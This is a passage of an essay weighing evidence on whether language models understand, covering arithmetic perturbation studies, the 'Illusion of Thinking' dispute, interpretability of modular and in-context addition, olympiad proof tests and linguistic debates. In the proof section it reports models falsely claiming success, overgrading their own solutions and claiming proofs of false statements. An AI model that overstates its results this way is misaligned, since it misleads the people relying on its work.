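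*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on altered school arithmetic problems. Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the best models, but adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, yet some models subtracted five. On problems like this, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points for the preview version of o1 and by more than 60 for the weakest models.

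Schoolchildren make a similar mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Of these, 76 calculated an age from the numbers. They had learned that school problems use every number in the text, and that habit got in the way of thinking about the situation, so their answers are weak evidence that they didn't know what an age is. A model may have learned the same habit from the same sort of problems. Its mistake would still be evidence that it misunderstood the story about the kiwis, but not that it misunderstands subtraction.

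The reversal curse, the finding that models often can't retrieve a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned, comes closer to satisfying the third premise. In one experiment, Berglund and colleagues invented facts about fictional people, so neither direction was more common on the web. After training on sentences that gave a description and then the name, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 97% of the time, but almost never the description from the name. It failed to use what "is" means. But Olga Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models on reversed text as well reduces the problem, so it isn't an unavoidable result of learning from text.

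In a 2024 study, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter analogies (if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?), some with a shuffled alphabet printed in the prompt. People did about as well with shuffled alphabets as with the usual one, while the models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which models of the time did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the puzzles about as well as people did, although people had no computer to help them. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models had trouble keeping track of positions rather than seeing the analogy.

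### The quarrel over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a study from Apple brought this kind of argument into the newspapers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. The prompt stated the rules, and a simulator checked every move. They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
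- **Checkers Jumping:** Swap n red and n blue pieces on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds almost always failed. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution procedure for Hanoi or Checkers Jumping didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues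 suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. They concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

Lawsen (2025) made two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply credited mostly to Claude Opus. The decisive one was that the study had marked models as failing impossible puzzles. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

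The other objection was that long solutions exceed the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, a 15-disk Hanoi solution takes some 330,000. Lawsen instead asked several models to write a program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Their success is weak evidence of understanding, because this program is a standard textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data.

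Output limits also can't explain why most models failed on puzzles with fewer than nine disks, where the solution would easily have fitted. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would leave moves out, not make illegal ones. The revised version drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. It adds that models mostly failed River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs.

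Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so length was no longer a problem, but Gemini still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of Gemini working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when given only solvable ones. These large puzzles are simple, though, because a boat for four lets one pair ferry the others across a pair at a time, with every actor always beside their own agent. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which has few solutions.

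Why would a model fail at a procedure that it has in its prompt? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that such failures are mistakes in carrying out a plan, not in reasoning. Small error rates add up quickly. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t moves with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that means:

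| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A sudden collapse can therefore result from a steady rate of slips, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't understand the larger puzzle. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. A model is given a list of words, each with a number. It then receives one word at a time and adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but in one comparison even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

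Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained mistakes, even ones the researchers had planted. Reasoning models largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

A steady error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that reasoning models typically set a puzzle up correctly and go wrong much later. It attributes the errors in the seven-disk puzzle to a failure to keep a consistent record of where the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and has it write the new position after each move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a correct move recorded wrongly.

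In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small OpenAI model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Each request contained the strategy and the current position and asked for a single move, and software chose the move by a vote among repeated answers. The model could evidently apply the rule in position after position when software kept a reliable record and protected against slips.

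Apple's results are good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable over long procedures, even when given the procedure, but not that they didn't understand it. A person who understands long division can also get a 200-digit division wrong, though she would probably notice a problem and check her work. The decline in how much the models wrote is harder to reconcile with understanding, because a solver that understood how much work remained would have reason to write more.

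### When a failure misleads

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two mistakes that come from treating people as the standard. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have prevented the model from using it. The other is to dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it.

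Spelling is a simple example of the first mistake. Models receive tokens, not letters, so a model can count the n's in "unhappiness" only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Someone who had only ever heard the word would have the same difficulty, but that wouldn't show that she didn't know what it meant.

A test may also require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. For example, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to judge sentences as well as its grammar. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences often reveals more knowledge than asking it directly.

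A model can have a general procedure and still get the answer wrong because another process inside it interferes. Millière and Buckner cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found components in language models that handle syllogisms the same way whatever they are about. But when a valid conclusion is false, what the model has learned about the world can override these components. People's beliefs interfere with their logic in a similar way.

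Comparisons with people can be unfair too. In one study of sentences with several nested clauses, the human participants had received training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. Andrew Lampinen showed in 2023 that a large model did better than the people had after a short prompt with a few examples. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend asking a model the same thing several times and in different words, since a single answer is a poor estimate of what it can do.

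These explanations can become excuses if nobody tests them. Someone who blames the instructions or the tokenizer should be able to show that the model succeeds without that obstacle. The output-length explanation failed this test on the eight-disk puzzle, because Gemini still made mistakes when it had to write only a few moves at a time.

### When a success misleads

Contamination means that the training data included test questions or very similar ones. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. The 2024 problems had been online longer and had more time to spread. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but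 the leading models' scores hardly changed. So contamination inflated some scores but doesn't explain the best models' success.

A model can also get new questions right for the wrong reason. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues asked models which premises and conclusions they took to be true. All four models were more accurate when the right answer agreed with their own view of whether the conclusion was true. This suggests they sometimes judged the conclusion alone, which works well on a test where most valid arguments have true conclusions.

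Altered tasks don't always prevent such shortcuts. If a researcher makes an argument about dogs absurd by changing "dogs" to "headphones", a model can change the word back and solve the familiar version. Wu and colleagues think this may be why scores on their altered logic task stayed fairly high.

### Games without instructions

A better way to prevent recitation is to use tasks that are unfamiliar from the start. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

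Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose, which makes it harder to argue that language models succeed only on what they have seen before. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day on another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

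The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 37-point gap came from the same model, so a large part of what looked like inability on the standard harness depended on how the software handled the record of earlier moves. A sceptic can give the software some of the credit, but needing such help doesn't rule out understanding, since a person who solves a long puzzle with a notepad still understands it.

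### Which errors would still count

Later progress doesn't affect conclusions about a particular model. GPT-4 usually got base-nine sums wrong in 2023, whatever later models can do, and a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months doesn't change what the models of March could do. But critics often want to draw conclusions about language models in general, which requires a failure that persists as the models change. A failure that disappears within months was probably due to the training, size or surrounding software of particular models.

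A fast rise in scores on an altered task does not establish understanding, because developers can train models on similar tasks once researchers publish it. Researchers can test for this by writing another variant after training has finished. If scores fall with each new variant, a critic who doubts that the model understands has a good case. If scores stop falling, she should give up the claim, and it helps if she says in advance how many variants that would take.

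The kind of error a model makes can also suggest how it reached its answer, which is lost when an accuracy score counts all errors alike. A model that gives 89 for 27 + 62 in base nine has given the base-ten answer, which suggests that it was reciting. A model that gives 110 has probably made a mistake in carrying.

The best evidence for the critic would be a model that is more accurate on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and whose wrong answers tend to be the right answers to the familiar version. The pattern would have to persist when the model gets clear instructions, a few examples and enough space to work through the steps, and people under the same conditions would have to not show it. The cipher results come closest, since decoding takes the same steps for likely and unlikely messages, and the effect remained in o1 even though it was much more accurate than earlier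 models. These results show that probability influenced how well the models carried out a rule, but not that they had no rule. o1 still decoded nearly half of the least likely messages, which it could hardly have done by guessing familiar phrases.

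## Whether language models understand mathematics

People can see seven plates but not the number seven, and mathematicians work with infinite sets that nobody could see in full. The objection that a language model has never perceived the things it talks about is therefore weaker for mathematics than for physical objects such as coconuts. Children learn to count with fingers and plates, which may give them an understanding of small numbers that text can't supply, but counting objects isn't enough to understand infinite sets.

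Mathematics may also avoid a problem with Bender and Koller's octopus, which could learn how everything on the islands is related without knowing which things have those relations. According to structuralism, a well-known view in the philosophy of mathematics, there is nothing more to a number than its relations to other numbers. If that is right, a system that learned all of those relations would have learned everything there is to know about numbers.

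The objection that a model only manipulates notation is stronger in mathematics than in other subjects. A schoolchild can multiply 47 by 36 by following rules for writing digits, without knowing why the rules work. Software can check a fully written-out proof in much the same way.

Some nineteenth-century mathematicians held that arithmetic is only the shuffling of notation. On this view, known as game formalism, numerals stand for nothing and a calculation is a series of permitted moves, as in chess. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, objected in 1903 that arithmetic applies to plates, planets and money, whereas a chess position describes nothing outside the game. He thought arithmetic could be applied because its equations express truths. Saying that a language model only shuffles notation is a criticism only if the formalists were wrong, since on their view mathematicians do the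 same. If Frege was right, one way to test the criticism is to see whether a model can apply its arithmetic to something other than sums.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as the hours do on a clock. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, which mathematicians write as 8 + 6 ≡ 2 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add in this way with the 113 numbers from 0 to 112. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

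The model soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz write that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

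Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

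cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 and 6, the first gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum. On the clock, 2 would score 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 would score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, would score −1.

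With 113 numbers on one circle, consecutive numbers are only about 3° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once and adding up the scores. Consecutive numbers are a different angle apart on each circle, from about 45° to 166°. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answers on either side of it about −2.

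The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Its predictions got significantly worse when they removed any one of the five circles, and improved when they removed everything except the five circles.

They also found that the network built the circles gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the circles need less weight than thousands of memorized answers. Accuracy jumped later, when this penalty removed the memorized answers. Without the penalty, or something like it, the network never grokked.

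This is "principled understanding", the highest of the tiers that Beckmann and Queloz describe. It should also impress someone who thinks of understanding as compression, since the network has replaced 12,769 answers with a little trigonometry. But the network fails Frege's test completely, because it can't apply its method to hours, plates or anything else. A structuralist could reply that it has fully grasped one tiny structure, but that structure is a very small part of what people understand about addition.

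A network's method may look messy only because of how researchers analyzed it. Networks can also grok modular multiplication, and earlier analyses of how they do it found a jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analyses, which arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Mod 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 6 is 3³, and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply them, one can add the exponents to get 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, just as 6 × 4 = 24 does. The network's method looks simple once the numbers are arranged by exponent.

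### How language models do sums

Findings about a network trained only on sums may not apply to one trained on the whole web. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four language models as they answered short arithmetic problems without writing out any steps. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron was most active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, no single neuron computed the answer, 158, but many neurons each raised its score a little, and together they made it the highest.

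Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorization. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern from 95% to about 66% on average, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. In a model whose training they could follow, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a better method replacing them. All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas a child sees separate digits and so can add column by column. The researchers accept that models that read digits separately might work differently.

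Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other works out that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it isn't how Claude found it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Like the shoppers' mistake about the stockings, this mismatch is poor evidence that Claude doesn't understand the subject. Many people would do this sum by adding 60 and subtracting 1, then write down the carrying if a teacher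 asked for their working.

Claude also uses its addition components in text that isn't explicitly about arithmetic. The researchers found the component for "6 plus 9 ends in 5" active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Frege's test was whether arithmetic can be applied, and here the model applied it without being told there was a sum to do.

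Llama 3.1 8B does something similar with the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though its activity represents the months in a circle and it could have gone halfway round. The circles it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve. The same 28 neurons help with plain sums, days of the week and months. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's account of its own work, reports that changing the internal sum changes the month the model gives. It adds that the researchers had to push the circles to many times their natural strength, so the intervention doesn't fully settle how the model normally works.

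Reusing one method for several problems suggests understanding, but this method often fails on calendar problems with larger sums. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but that its accuracy over sums up to 96 is only 36.3%. Someone who understood that months repeat would see at once that 60 months after August is August.

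Researchers differ on whether language models add with an algorithm or a bag of tricks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models add by combining helices, which are circles stretched out along a line, much as Nanda's network combines circles. Nikankin and colleagues consider such features only part of a more complicated mechanism. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a heuristic such as "the answer ends in 8" describes a position on a circle of ten digits, and a last digit together with a good enough estimate determines a number. If a model's heuristics always determined the right answer, they would amount to an algorithm, though not one taught in schools. Llama3-8B's heuristics don't always do so, because on some sums they give the right answer too little support.

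Mental arithmetic is a small part of mathematics. According to a well-known story, the great mathematician Alexander Grothendieck once gave 57 (3 × 19) as an example of a prime number, but nobody concludes from this that he didn't understand primes.

### From bluffing to new theorems

Proofs are a better test, because a solver has to show why a statement is true. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave reasoning models the six problems from the March 2025 US olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The study eventually covered 11 models. Some had matched top human contestants in competitions that require only a final number, but here human experts graded whole proofs, and the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 scored below 5%.

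The models' solutions often called a crucial step trivial, or assumed without proof that a pattern found in small cases always held. One problem was to find every whole number k for which a certain formula gives a whole number. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for giving one number in a box at the end. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know that they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. The models also graded proofs poorly. The model o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points on average, while human graders had given them 0.9.

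These results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could find answers without knowing what makes a proof work, but they turned out to be very little use for judging later models. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 US olympiad. Language models did the first round of grading, and the researchers then reviewed all the solutions by hand.

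GPT-5.5 also answered 74% of a set of questions based on new research papers. But *Beyond Benchmarks* adds that language models still frequently claim to prove false statements. These claims are a more serious sign that models lack understanding than a low score would be, because someone who understands why a theorem holds will often see where the proof of a slightly altered version would fail and notice that the new version can't be true.

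The top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had corrected the problems in between. The benchmark checks final answers, not proofs, so the score doesn't show how many of Astra's answers came with a sound argument.

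On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the result described in the paper's title. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Specialists have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts, and judging which ones matter will take even longer.

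If even a modest share of the new results hold up, the model can't have copied them from its training data. But discovery alone doesn't prove understanding. In 1996, a program called EQP searched systematically through consequences of the axioms and settled an algebra question that had been open for about 60 years, yet few people would say it understood algebra. EQP was built for one narrow kind of problem, though. A blind search would get nowhere on hundreds of problems from different fields, so something in the newer model must be guiding it towards promising steps. It remains unclear whether that includes a grasp of why the proofs work.

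### What understanding a proof adds to checking it

The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that a few people understand a proof once they have checked that each step is correct, but that most also want to know why the steps come in that order. Until they do, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi use this remark, along with their computer made of dominoes, to argue against the idea that understanding is having a world model. Their best example is a proof by Don Zagier.

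In 1990, Zagier proved in a single sentence that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Take 13. The positive whole numbers that satisfy x² + 4yz = 13 form three triples (x, y, z), namely (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier's rule turns each triple into a triple from the same list:

- If x < y − z, it becomes (x + 2z, z, y − x − z).
- If y − z < x < 2y, it becomes (2y − x, y, x − y + z).
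- If x > 2y, it becomes (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

The rule exchanges (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) as it is. For any prime of this kind, it pairs off all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd. Exchanging y and z pairs the triples differently. Since an odd number of triples can't all be paired, this exchange must leave at least one unchanged, and in that triple y equals z. For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

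Anyone who knows school algebra can check this, but the rule seems arbitrary, and many mathematicians who can verify the proof struggle to understand it. It helps to picture a square with sides of length x and a y-by-z rectangle attached to each side, like the sails of a windmill. Zagier's rule divides the same outline into a different square and four different rectangles. The picture doesn't make the proof more certain, but it shows why someone might think of the rule.

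In 2008, the logician Jeremy Avigad suggested that understanding a proof means having a range of abilities. The table shows how five of the abilities he listed apply to Zagier's proof.

| Ability | In Zagier's proof | Tests of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in details on request | Show that the rule always gives another triple from the list | Olympiad graders deduct points for gaps, and Lean accepts none |
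| Say where each assumption is needed | 21 also leaves a remainder of 1, but it isn't prime. The rule leaves two of its triples alone, so their number is even and the argument fails | MathArena checks whether models reject false statements, which covers part of this |
| Pick out the key step | The rule leaves exactly one triple alone | Not scored in the olympiads or on MathArena |
| Explain why a step is natural | Describe the windmill | Not scored |
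| Give an overview | Pair off the same set in two different ways | Not scored |

Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris (2024) offer a more unified account, in which understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. Someone who has reconstructed the plan of Zagier's proof knows that he needed an odd number of triples and used the strange rule to get one. This would explain why the abilities on Avigad's list tend to go together, since a person who knows what each step is for can say which one matters most and what would happen without it.

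Gupta and Pruthi argue that a system that only tracks the steps of a proof could verify it but couldn't do the last three things in the table. That seems right, but they don't show that language models only track steps. Asking a chatbot about Zagier's proof wouldn't show whether it does more than that, because so many people have written about the proof that the chatbot could be repeating what they wrote.

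New proofs would be much better test material. A mathematician could add a correct but pointless detour to one of OpenAI's manuscripts and ask a model that had never seen the manuscript which steps the proof didn't need. Lean would accept the proof with or without the detour, so the model couldn't find it just by checking each step and would have to work out what each step was for.

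## Whether language models are theories of human language

Lean checks a proof against rules that people wrote into the software. Nobody wrote the rules of English grammar into a language model, yet its sentences rarely break them. Linguists disagree about what this success means, and they are often arguing about three different claims:

1. Language models have mastered the grammar of a language.
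2. They show how a learner can acquire grammar.
3. They are themselves scientific theories of human language.

The first claim could be true without the second. A model might master English only because it had read far more words than any child hears, and that would reveal little about how children learn. The second could be true without the third, because a model might work out grammar from examples but store it in a way that people don't.

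None of these claims implies that a model understands what anyone says. A good grammar book of Finnish is a theory of Finnish, but it doesn't understand Finnish. Conversely, a tourist who constantly makes grammatical mistakes in a language can still understand directions in it.

### Testing a model's grammar

In 1957 Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Presumably nobody had ever used either that sentence or the ungrammatical "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", so he expected any statistical model to treat the two as equally remote from English. He concluded that grammar can't be a matter of statistics.

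Raw probability is a poor guide to grammar, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired" because the second uses rarer words.

Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single feature. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A program that only counted sequences of up to four words would fail this test, because "keys" is too far from the verb. On sentences like this, GPT-2 always preferred the right verb when the subject was plural, and 79% of the time when it was singular. People produce the right verb about 85% of the time.

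A model could still pass some of these tests by using shortcuts. To rule that out, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets", but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The text therefore fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. On new sentences where the rules conflicted, the models made the verb agree with the subject, as people do.

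Interventions, such as Lasri and colleagues' erasure of number information, provide further evidence. In 2025 Sasha Boguraev and colleagues intervened on models processing constructions such as "What did Ana buy?" and "the book that Ana bought", in which a phrase is separated from the verb it belongs with. They found that the models use partly the same internal structure to process these constructions.

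The first claim is therefore fairly secure for English, but the evidence for other languages is thinner. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier paper, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept that models have real shortcomings in languages such as Icelandic.

### Formal and functional competence

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people have in mind. The two are separable in people, since some patients with severe aphasia lose most of their language but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Mahowald and colleagues judged the language models of the time to be very good at formal competence but uneven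 at functional competence.

GPT-2's advice to punch the bear is grammatically correct, which makes it an extreme example of the gap between grammar and understanding. The gap can also be much narrower. In 2022 Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues found that BERT and two similar models recognized the construction in "The more you practise, the better you play" but couldn't use its meaning to draw a simple conclusion.

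Many sentences require both kinds of competence. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", grammar allows "it" to refer to either object, and readers can tell which only from what they know about trophies and suitcases. Still, the distinction is useful for judging evidence, because fluent writing is not evidence that a model can reason, and a mistake in reasoning doesn't show that it has failed to learn the language.

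### Piantadosi against Chomsky

Chomsky holds that children are born with a Universal Grammar, an innate system specific to language that limits which grammars they can learn. In March 2023 he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT has no such limits. They wrote that such programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). If so, the programs can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

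The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew the opposite conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024). He pointed out that the models learned grammar even though developers built in none of the principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary. He also claimed that the models are theories of language, as Marco Baroni had argued in 2022. Baroni proposed that an untrained network is a theory about which grammars a learner can acquire, and that a trained network is a grammar of one language, which predicts which sentences speakers will accept.

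To explain how training could produce a theory, Piantadosi imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with the square of distance. She writes an equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

She then finds the value of α that best fits her measurements. A value near 1 supports the first law and a value near 0 supports the second, so fitting α is a way of choosing between the theories. Piantadosi says that training a language model does the same with billions of parameters. He thinks the trained model contains the resulting theory, although it is hard to read.

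A weakness of the comparison is that the physicist ends up with a law she can state. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits, but they could extract no sensible law from it, so good predictions don't guarantee that the weights contain a theory worth extracting.

In a 2023 reply to Piantadosi, the linguist Roni Katzir objected, among other things, that models get some basic grammar wrong. English speakers accept "the man that Mary met and that John will call", but not "the man that Mary met and that John will call Ed". ChatGPT preferred a sentence of the second kind, and Katzir and two colleagues had earlier found that four other models failed on this pattern.

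Katzir also argued that models lack the distinction between competence and performance. People stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but many can work it out with more time. He thought more time wouldn't help a language model, so its errors had to come from faulty knowledge. This contrast is weaker now that reasoning models often do better when they write out more steps.

Katzir's most serious objection concerns what human languages have in common. No known language has a word "gleeb", used like "every" or "most", such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. The meaning itself isn't strange, since "Boys outnumber smokers" expresses it. Linguists explain such gaps by innate biases, and Katzir sees nothing in a language model that would produce these gaps. This doesn't count against a model's mastery of English, but a theory of human language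 should help explain them.

### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

Chomsky and his co-authors based their claim about impossible languages on a single experiment, a 2020 study by Mitchell and Bowers of an older kind of network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). Linguists don't agree on which languages are impossible. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) discusses Andrea Moro's definition, under which a language is impossible if its rules depend on a word's position in the sequence and not on the structure of the sentence.

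Kallini and colleagues made their impossible languages by altering about 100 million words of English, then trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch five times on each language. The table shows some of the rules applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", treating each word as one token.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle every sentence at random | messy He bookshelf his cleans very |
| Shuffle all sentences of the same length in the same way | very bookshelf He messy cleans his |
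| Shuffle each group of three tokens in the same way | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Insert a marker (R) at random and reverse everything after it | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Replace the verb's ending with a marker (S) four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

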